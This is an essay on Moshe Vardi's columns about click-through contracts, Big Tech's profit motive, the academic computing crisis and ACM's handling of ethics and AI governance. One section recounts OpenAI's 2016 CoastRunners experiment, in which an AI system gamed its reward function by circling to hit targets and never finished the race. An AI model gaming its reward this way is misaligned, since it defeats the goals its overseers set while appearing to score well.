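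Vardi's September 2023 column, *To Regulate Tech, Nullify Click-Through Contracts*, which Rice's Baker Institute republished, calls on legislatures to void all click-through contracts. He answers the objection that governments should stay out of markets by arguing that contracts only work because governments enforce them, so a government is entitled to decide which ones it will enforce. He disputes the idea that users consent to these contracts. Microsoft's licence ran to more than 15,000 words in 2020, and according to the *New York Times*, an average person would need 76 working days to read all the privacy policies they agree to in a year. Vardi also blames liability waivers for the poor state of cybersecurity, because a company has less reason to fix security holes if its customers have signed away the right to sue.

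If courts stopped enforcing click-through contracts, ordinary law would apply. Someone whose new laptop failed could rely on sales law, and customers with the same complaint could go to court together. The effect on privacy is harder to predict. Where the law does little to restrict data collection, companies could keep collecting data without the contract, and could be released from promises in their own terms. Vardi accepts that new laws would probably be necessary and wants legislatures to write them.

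Vardi points out that he can buy a car with a cashier's check and sign only the forms that transfer ownership, and he asks why he should have to sign a 15,000-word agreement for a laptop. The question is a good one for laptops, but a social network is a continuing service that needs its users' permission to display their photographs and some rules for closing accounts. A short statute could supply these, but someone would have to draft it for thousands of very different services.

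*Defeating the Empire of Forms* (Hoffman, 2023), published two months later, makes a narrower proposal. Written contracts would be unenforceable only for purchases below about $100 and jobs paying less than $15 an hour, where only oral agreements would bind. Companies selling goods for between $100 and $500 could choose whether to use a written form, and larger deals would still have to be in writing. A free social network would presumably fall into the lowest band. Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that many forms do little even for the companies, which issue them because phones and tablets have made getting someone's agreement cost almost nothing. He thinks most scholars are wrong to assume that companies use these forms to exploit people.

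Hoffman also explains why smaller reforms have failed. Companies keep printing terms that legislatures have banned, and customers who don't know about the bans obey them. Federal arbitration law prevents states from singling out arbitration clauses. If written forms were unenforceable, there would be no clause to dispute.

The case for keeping standard contracts is reasonable, and Hoffman reports much of it. Abolishing them would be disruptive and would leave some customers worse off. Some scholars argue that lower costs for businesses tend to mean lower prices. The rules that would replace the forms are no more negotiable than the forms, and a standard contract at least puts the terms in one place. Liability waivers also protect hobbyists who give away a program and could not afford a lawsuit over a bug, and Vardi's column makes no exception for them.

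Vardi later moved away from simply voiding the contracts. In a law article, *Better Digital Contracts*, Frischmann and Vardi (2024) still want to abolish one-click agreements, but they call a return to paper "a fool's errand". They would redesign the software to slow people down. The law would require "demonstrably informed consent", so a company would need reliable evidence that a customer had understood the important terms. The software could teach people what the terms mean, confirm that they understood and authenticate the agreement. For instance, a company that wanted to sell location data might have to explain this and then ask the user a question about it before continuing.

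This would address the cause Hoffman identifies, because agreement would no longer be nearly effortless. A company that had to test its customers on every important term would have a good reason to write fewer of them. But the tests would also take up customers' time. People would probably put up with a quiz to keep using a network where all their friends are, but might give up on a new rival's, so the rule could protect the companies Vardi most wants to weaken. Understanding a contract also does not give anyone the power to change it. In 2023 Vardi wanted people to have the "freedom not to contract", and someone who passes the quiz but cannot do without the service still lacks that freedom.

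Courts and legislatures have moved some way in this direction, mostly by policing particular terms or how websites present them. Since 1993 a European Union directive has protected consumers from unfair terms in contracts they had no chance to negotiate. In 2022 an American federal appeals court refused to hold two people to terms that a website had mentioned in tiny grey print near a button. Both approaches leave click-through contracts in place. An American company can often meet the court's standard by using larger type, which will not make its customers any more likely to read the terms.

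### The boat race and the profit motive

Vardi's January 2026 column, *Techno-Optimism, Techno-Pessimism, and Techno-Realism*, takes its main image from an experiment that OpenAI described in 2016. Researchers trained an AI system to play a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score under a rule called the reward function. Points came from hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a boat collecting points would also finish the race. Instead, the system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat crashed into others and caught fire, but it still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

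Vardi sees profit as a company's reward function. Society may hope that companies pursuing profit will also serve the public, but they may instead behave like the AI in a boat-racing game that kept scoring points by driving its burning boat in circles. He illustrates this with OpenAI's history. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to make money for investors. In 2019 it created a profit-making arm to raise capital, and in 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, which may pursue a social purpose as well as profit. The non-profit kept formal control.

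The comparison needs care, because the researchers wanted a boat that finished the race and were surprised when theirs did not, while shareholders who want profit and get it are not surprised. For them the reward function works perfectly, and it is faulty only from the point of view of the public, which lets companies exist and gives their owners limited liability because it expects some general benefit. This reading of the metaphor fits Vardi's case for regulation, because fines, taxes and liability all change what a company earns for a given action. OpenAI fits the original example better than most companies, since it started with a goal other than profit. But its managers could answer that a charity could never have paid for the computing power needed to reach that goal.

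A company's incentives are also harder to change than those of a boat in a game. The researchers could rewrite the boat's scoring rule whenever they liked, but companies lobby against changes to the rules that decide their profits, as Vardi complained in 2019.

The column also criticises *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, by Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024). One of its nine authors is David Patterson, who helped recruit Vardi as editor years earlier. The paper concedes that with widely used technologies, "commercial interest tends to be the predominant guiding factor". It asks people who work in AI to pursue the common good, as a middle way between leaving AI alone and overregulating it. The boat race illustrates the difficulty with this plan, which depends on good intentions while the scoring stays the same. Some of its authors also have a direct interest in that scoring. According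 to Shaping AI, the project's website, Jeff Dean is Google's chief scientist and John Hennessy chairs the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

However, the plan does not rely on good intentions alone. Cuéllar and colleagues want AI to help people do their jobs, taking over the drudgery first. They would use it in fields where customers buy much more when prices fall. Programmers became far more productive between 1970 and 2020, yet the United States ended up with 11 times as many. On farms, where demand barely grows, higher productivity eliminated jobs. The paper sets 18 research milestones, and a shorter version, published under the same title in the same issue of *Communications* as Vardi's column, suggests prizes of $1 million or more for reaching them. Governments and companies could also commit to buying a useful product before it exists, which would change the incentives.

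The two sides disagree less about regulation than their quarrel suggests. The shorter version names social networking as a prime example of technology that the industry released without fully considering its effects, and it calls thoughtful governance "essential". The longer one praises US agencies for setting car safety and emissions standards that individual manufacturers might have struggled to adopt alone. Vardi has made much the same point about cars since 2017. The remaining disagreement is mostly about trust. The magazine version proposes a partnership between governments, universities and companies, partly to remove "bureaucratic roadblocks".

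The example of the programmers is weak reassurance for now, because it stops in 2020 and the job market has since worsened. In *Whither Computing?*, his July 2026 column in Communications of the ACM, Vardi writes that technology companies are laying off developers by the tens of thousands. Senior developers tell him that AI tools have made them much more productive, but he asks how anyone will become a senior developer if the junior jobs disappear. Advertised software jobs in the United States peaked in 2022, before these tools were widespread, so AI explains only part of the decline, and demand may still catch up.

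### Who does the research, and the question of extinction

The companies also increasingly decide what computer scientists study. In July 2024, Vardi asked whether computing was a discipline in crisis and called for a community-wide conversation about AI. He answered yes in his November 2025 column, *Computing Is Indeed a Discipline in Crisis*. He argues that AI research and investment are moving to large corporations, while American universities face shrinking federal research budgets, fewer foreign students and worse job prospects for their graduates. The summary on the magazine's site contrasts the tens of billions of dollars Silicon Valley is spending on the "AGI dream", AI that could match people across most tasks, with a "severe drought" in academic research.

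American universities have few alternatives to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for nearly 80% of their fundamental computing research, according to the Computing Research Association. The association represents the field's academic departments and laboratories, so it has a stake in the argument. Universities are also losing researchers to industry. An article on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, cites a 2025 study based on nearly seven million papers. In its model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This ratio compares the researchers most likely to leave with a group that rarely does, so it doesn't show how many leave in total. But losing even a few of the most promising young researchers could hurt universities.

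The article adds that universities provide independent criticism of the industry, which is harder for company employees to offer. This gives Vardi's complaint more weight than a plea for funding would have. The companies are only partly to blame, however, because the government is making the cuts. Vardi had spent years criticising these companies' political influence, but in an earlier 2025 column, *Big Tech, You Need Academia. Speak Up!*, he asked them to defend the universities, presumably because he thought the government would listen to them.

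He has written much less about whether AI could destroy humanity. In the September 2023 column he remarks that the debate "is now about human extinction" before turning to contract law. His July 2026 column, on the future of computing, covers jobs, teaching and the industry's reputation as "evil", but does not mention extinction. Cuéllar and colleagues also set aside the more distant prospects, saying only that AGI deserves serious study and that progress towards it may speed up both the benefits and the risks.

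Vardi applies the boat race example to the companies that build AI systems. OpenAI published it as a warning about the machines themselves, and AI safety researchers often use it to show how a capable system might pursue the wrong goal with disastrous results. A reader can share both worries, since a company that earns more by releasing a system early has less reason to check beforehand what goal the system is pursuing.

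## What Vardi asked of ACM, and what ACM and its magazine did

ACM has considerable standing in computing, though it cannot fine a company or void its contracts. According to *New role* (Crick, 2026), a note by ACM's incoming secretary/treasurer, it has 103,009 members, more than half of them outside the United States, and sponsors 250 conferences and workshops a year. It also writes the profession's code of ethics and chooses the winners of the Turing Award. Vardi has been asking ACM to use this standing since 2018.

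### The task force that came to nothing

Vardi first argued that ACM had to do more about the social problems computing raises in a January 2018 column on CPSR, a defunct campaign group. When he made the case again in 2023, he listed efforts ACM was already involved in, including policy committees in the United States and Europe, the Code of Ethics, and the Partnership on AI, a coalition founded by large technology companies. He thought these efforts were scattered and wanted a central group within ACM to lead them.

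In response to the 2018 column, ACM's leaders asked Vardi to convene a task force on how the society could become a leading voice on social responsibility. He presented its recommendations to the Executive Committee in April 2019. Vardi described the reaction as "a thundering silence" in his mid-2022 column, *An Association of the Members, by the Members, for the Members*.

This is the only one of his requests with direct evidence that a column led ACM to act, and that evidence is his own account. He led the task force, so he is hardly neutral. He also does not say what it recommended, so outsiders cannot tell whether ACM's leaders neglected a sensible plan or had good reasons to drop it. ACM's leaders were also hearing from other members. CEO Update's *Social issues key for Hanson* reports that ACM's chief executive, Vicki Hanson, said in 2018 that recent events had driven members to ask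 the society to take a stand.

The 2022 column describes a second failure, the Future of Computing Academy, which ACM announced in January 2017 to bring younger professionals into shaping the society. The launch got a "publicity blitz", but ACM's council approved dissolving the academy in 2021, and the only statement Vardi could find was a blog post by the academy's leaders. People he asked gave him conflicting explanations. He settled on the old saying that everyone wants change but no one wants to change. That describes both cases but doesn't really explain them, since a shortage of money or volunteers would have looked much the same from outside.

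Yannis Ioannidis became ACM's president in July 2022, at about the time this column appeared. In his first letter to members, *To the Members of ACM*, he conceded that the Code lacked "support mechanisms" for educating professionals. He promised campaigns, special events and a hotline for advice on ethical questions. He then set up ten presidential task forces under the name "ACM 4.0", as he reported in Communications of the ACM. One was to spread knowledge of the Code and study how to make it relevant to companies as well as individuals. Another was to attract younger people, and a third was to re-examine the bylaws, including how well the council represents the members.

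These tasks closely match Vardi's complaints, but Ioannidis traced them to his own election platform and to questions members raised during the campaign, and he did not mention Vardi. The later work on ethics was mostly educational. According to the *FY24 COPE Committee Report*, ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics planned workshops for people who felt unsure about computing ethics, and a project to match the Code to ACM's model curriculum. This work may help engineers recognise a problem, but the Code still does not bind their employers.

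### Four words about the public good

In his March 2020 column, *Advancing Computing as a Science and Profession–But to What End?*, Vardi asked that ACM's purpose be "to advance the science and profession of computing for the public good", according to the summary in Communications of the ACM. The column takes its title from ACM's motto.

ACM still uses the old motto, which appears in the July 2026 issue of Communications of the ACM. Its longer mission statement, which Ioannidis quoted in 2022, does promise to serve "both professional and public interests", but it falls short of what Vardi wanted because it doesn't say which should come first when they conflict. For example, an advertising system that harms its users may still provide well-paid work for thousands of ACM members.

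Vardi's wording would have formally put the public first, but it probably would have had no more effect in a statement of purpose than in the Code of Ethics, which already contains much the same words. By 2025, Vardi had decided that computing had an ethics crisis despite the Code.

### Google's money

In the more pointed March 2022 column, *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, Vardi called the surveillance business unethical and asked what this meant for ACM's ties to the companies that run it. He found one part of ACM that had faced the question, the ACM Conference for Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). It suspended its sponsorship relationship with Google after Timnit Gebru's departure from the company and the firing of Margaret Mitchell, saying briefly that having Google as a sponsor in 2021 "would not be in the best interests of the community".

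FAccT made this decision before the column appeared, so the column could not have prompted it. The decision shows that an ACM conference could turn away a powerful sponsor. Apart from FAccT, Vardi had seen "practically no serious discussion" within ACM of its relationship with such companies. His main example was the Turing Award, whose $1 million prize Google supports.

In spring 2026 ACM still described the award as carrying "a $1 million prize with financial support provided by Google". Vardi did not accuse Google of influencing who wins or ask ACM to return the money. But ACM could probably do without Google's money. Crick puts the society's annual revenue "comfortably in nine figures", so the prize is less than 1% of it. Much of that revenue presumably goes into running conferences, but ACM could also offer a smaller prize, and few computer scientists would value the award less.

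The column also raised a problem with how ACM gives awards. Anyone who nominates or endorses a candidate for an ACM award must now attest that, to the best of their knowledge, the candidate has not violated the Code or ACM's core values. Vardi asked how this standard applies to the officers and technical leaders of companies whose business he considers unethical.

The attestation does not settle this. A nominator who sees nothing wrong with targeted advertising can honestly sign it for the executive who built the system, even if someone who agrees with Vardi perhaps could not. It works better for misconduct that nearly everyone condemns, such as plagiarism or harassment. To answer Vardi's question, ACM would have to decide whether designing or running such a business breaks the Code, and how far up the management the responsibility goes. That would be awkward for a society with so many members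 in the industry. ACM does have a process for complaints about individuals. In March 2023 the magazine ran an article, *After the Complaint: What Should ACM Disclose?*, which researchr lists in the same issue as one of Vardi's columns.

A reader on the technology news site Slashdot answered Vardi with a story about a former employer, a maker of video surveillance equipment, that gave up a profitable business. After learning in court that a government agency had flagrantly misused its most advanced system, the company stopped dealing with the agency, and within three months it had decided to leave the surveillance market. It cut its staff by 75%, developed a new communications product and won orders for it, then collapsed when it could not borrow in the 2008 credit crunch. The account is anonymous, and nobody can check it. If it is true, managers can act on principle at great cost to their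 company, but that cost also suggests why Vardi doubted in 2019 that many would.

### What drew an official answer

Gabriele Kotsis, then ACM's president, published a reply to one column, *The Agency Trilemma and ACM* (May 2021), in which Vardi wrote about the gap between ACM's members, its elected officers and its paid staff. She wrote in Communications of the ACM that the column "misrepresents some decisions and actions" concerning open access, the policy of making research papers free to read.

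ACM's officers probably answered Vardi's criticism about publishing because he had described decisions they had made, and they thought he had described them wrongly and could correct him. His March 2022 column on ethics ended by calling for "difficult and nuanced conversations", which gave them nothing to correct and no particular decision to make. Publishing brings in a lot of money, which could also explain why they answered one criticism and not the other, but that explanation is less simple.

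Open access also shows what ACM can do when it has a definite goal. ACM set a target of making all its publications open access by January 2026, and *Communications* is now free to read. Vardi never gave ACM a comparable target for its dealings with Google, such as a deadline for publishing a policy on corporate sponsors.

### Who should lead the conversation about AI

The arrival of ChatGPT gave Vardi a new reason to press ACM. The summary of his March 2023 Communications of the ACM column, *Who Is Responsible Around Here?*, reads "Let us stop talking about Responsible AI" and calls on computing professionals to accept responsibility themselves, "starting with ACM!" The column also discusses an ACM policy statement and the White House's non-binding "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights".

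ACM's American and European policy committees had already published principles for responsible algorithmic systems in October 2022, covering matters such as transparency, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. In June 2023, three months after the column, ACM's policy arm published principles for generative AI, which produces text and images. These called for legal limits on its use where necessary to reduce harm, and for human oversight of high-risk systems. The timing does not show that Vardi influenced them, since many organisations were issuing AI principles by mid-2023.

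Vardi asked for something larger in his July 2024 Communications column, *Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?* The column starts from a survey of thousands of AI researchers, who worried about false information, mass manipulation and authoritarian control, among other risks. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, but broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks deserved higher priority. Vardi then searched the call for papers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, for the word "risk". He found it only in a warning that papers breaking the rules "risk being removed without consideration". This search is a poor test of whether the conference takes the risks of AI seriously, because researchers often discuss the same problems under the heading of safety, and Vardi acknowledges that NeurIPS has its own code of ethics.

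His better argument is that AI risk, like climate change, is a problem individuals cannot solve by acting alone, yet no single body can speak for AI researchers. NeurIPS, which drew more than 13,000 people in 2023, has its own foundation. Two older AI conferences belong to two other societies, and attempts to bring those together have failed. ACM's interest group on AI sponsors none of the major AI conferences, and there is a general sense that ACM "lost" the field years ago. Vardi therefore asked "one of our professional societies", not necessarily ACM, to take up CPSR's work and convene a community-wide conversation about the future of AI.

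At least one reader, Norberto Patrignani, offered to collaborate if a team could be found. He is a former CPSR member who teaches computer ethics in Turin and sits on ACM's ethics committee. But the column also identifies an obstacle in the size of the technology companies. Six were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their research budgets far exceeded what governments spent on computing research. Even if the researchers at a conference agreed to slow some line of work, their employers could continue it.

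ACM scheduled its first AI Leadership Summit for 30 August to 2 September 2026 in Atlanta. On its event page, ACM said it wanted to build "shared understanding and practical pathways" towards AI that strengthens society. Georgia Tech (2026) described the aim as bringing together experts from many disciplines and sectors. wal.sh's *ACM AI Leadership Summit 2026* puts the number of speakers at more than 40. Those ACM advertised included the Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Andrew Barto, the United Nations' technology envoy, Microsoft's chief scientist and a cellist who leads research on AI and music. The summit sounds much like the conversation Vardi had asked for, but *ACM AI Leadership Summit 2026* credits the idea to leaders from across ACM, including its elected officers and interest groups.

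Elisa Bertino, ACM's vice president and chair of the organising committee, expected a "milestone event", according to Knowledgespeak's *ACM announces AI Leadership Summit in Atlanta, August 2026*. All these descriptions date from before the summit, so they show what ACM intended but not whether participants agreed on anything. The programme promised four days of keynotes, panels and discussions, a format that doesn't require participants to reach decisions.

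Vardi's July 2026 column, *Whither Computing?*, appeared opposite an advertisement for the summit but did not mention it. He had recently met 20 doctoral students who wondered whether they had been right to choose computer science. They worried about research grants, which pay their stipends, and about falling enrolments, which would mean fewer academic jobs. They were also uneasy about joining an industry with a bad reputation. Vardi asked ACM's incoming leaders for a "deep conversation" about what it means today to advance computing "as a science and profession", a phrase he had already questioned in 2020.

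This time he proposed a model, the offshoring task force he had co-chaired twenty years earlier. Employment figures could help answer that group's main question and address some of the students' worries, but they cannot establish what a profession is for. Official backing would not guarantee a result either, since ACM's leaders had also asked for the social-responsibility task force.

ACM may not be the natural host. *Wither/Whither the ACM* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, points out that ACM holds no annual meeting for the whole field and shares its role with several other bodies. The Computing Research Association, for instance, leads on research and brings together the heads of university departments. The post says that this arrangement worked well while computing was growing, but that AI is now forcing the field to rethink how it does research, publishes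 and teaches.

### The magazine and its editors

Vardi influenced *Communications* most clearly while he ran it and could decide what it covered. His later influence is much harder to trace because his successors care about many of the same things. In October 2017, three months before Vardi's column on CPSR, Chien (2017) argued in *Computing Is a Profession* that computing, like medicine and law, had to meet high ethical standards.

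Andrew Chien went further in a 2022 editorial in Communications of the ACM. He wanted ACM to be "a powerful global voice" for the profession and to speak truth to technology giants and governments. He also wanted it to grow from about 100,000 members to 500,000 by 2032, which he calculated would take growth of about 17% a year. At that rate ACM would have had around 160,000 members by 2025, but it had 103,009. Chien argued that a society needs breadth to represent its profession. He put the profession at 55 million people worldwide, and ACM's members are about 0.2% of them.

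In a July 2026 editorial in Communications of the ACM, *Wither ACM? Publish and Perish?*, his successor, James Larus, argued that ACM had turned from a professional society into a publisher. Larus wrote that ACM rarely takes positions on important topics, and that the few it has published have not influenced public debate. He had not seen ACM mentioned in the "furious debates" about AI's future.

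ACM's AI principles show that it takes positions, but Larus is probably right about their influence. ACM can also be very cautious, unlike the outspoken society Chien had in mind. When members worried about President Trump's executive orders in 2025, ACM acknowledged their concerns about its publishing, conferences and work on inclusion, then reaffirmed its commitment to its "mission and core values".

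Larus's financial evidence is weaker, because he appears to have mistaken the accounts of ACM's publishing operation for those of the whole society. He writes that memberships brought in $1.4 million of ACM's $25.2 million total revenue in 2024, against $19.3 million from its digital library, and that ACM would go out of business if it stopped publishing. But the article he cites is about ACM's publications finances, and Crick puts ACM's revenue in nine figures, roughly four times Larus's total or more. The membership figure also works out at about $14 a member, a third of what even students pay. Larus's point that membership has barely grown in three decades while computing has boomed does not depend on these figures.

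In the same issue, Larus and Vardi both asked ACM's members to discuss what the society should become. This shows that they shared a worry, but not that one persuaded the other. Neither Chien's editorial nor Larus's mentions Vardi's columns, and the magazine has not credited the columns with changing its stance.

Outside ACM, people sometimes take Vardi's opinions for the magazine's. Slashdot, which runs many reader-submitted stories, posted an item on his January 2024 column from a reader called theodp under the headline "Blaming Social Media, ACM Publication Argues Computing 'Has Blood On Its Hands'." A year later, the same reader's item on the ethics-crisis column carried the headline "Communications of the ACM Asks: Is It Ethical To Work For Big Tech?" The text of both items named Vardi as the writer, but the headlines gave his arguments an institutional weight that ACM had never given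 them.

In the replies to theodp in *Is It Ethical To Work For Big Tech?*, one reader observed that engineers in other fields often carry formal responsibility for their work and may have the authority to halt a project, while software engineers have neither. Teaching programmers ACM's Code would not give them that authority. Another reader, retired from a career mostly in the American defence industry, had cancelled memberships of both ACM and the IEEE, the engineers' society, partly because both took positions the reader disagreed with and offered no way to object.
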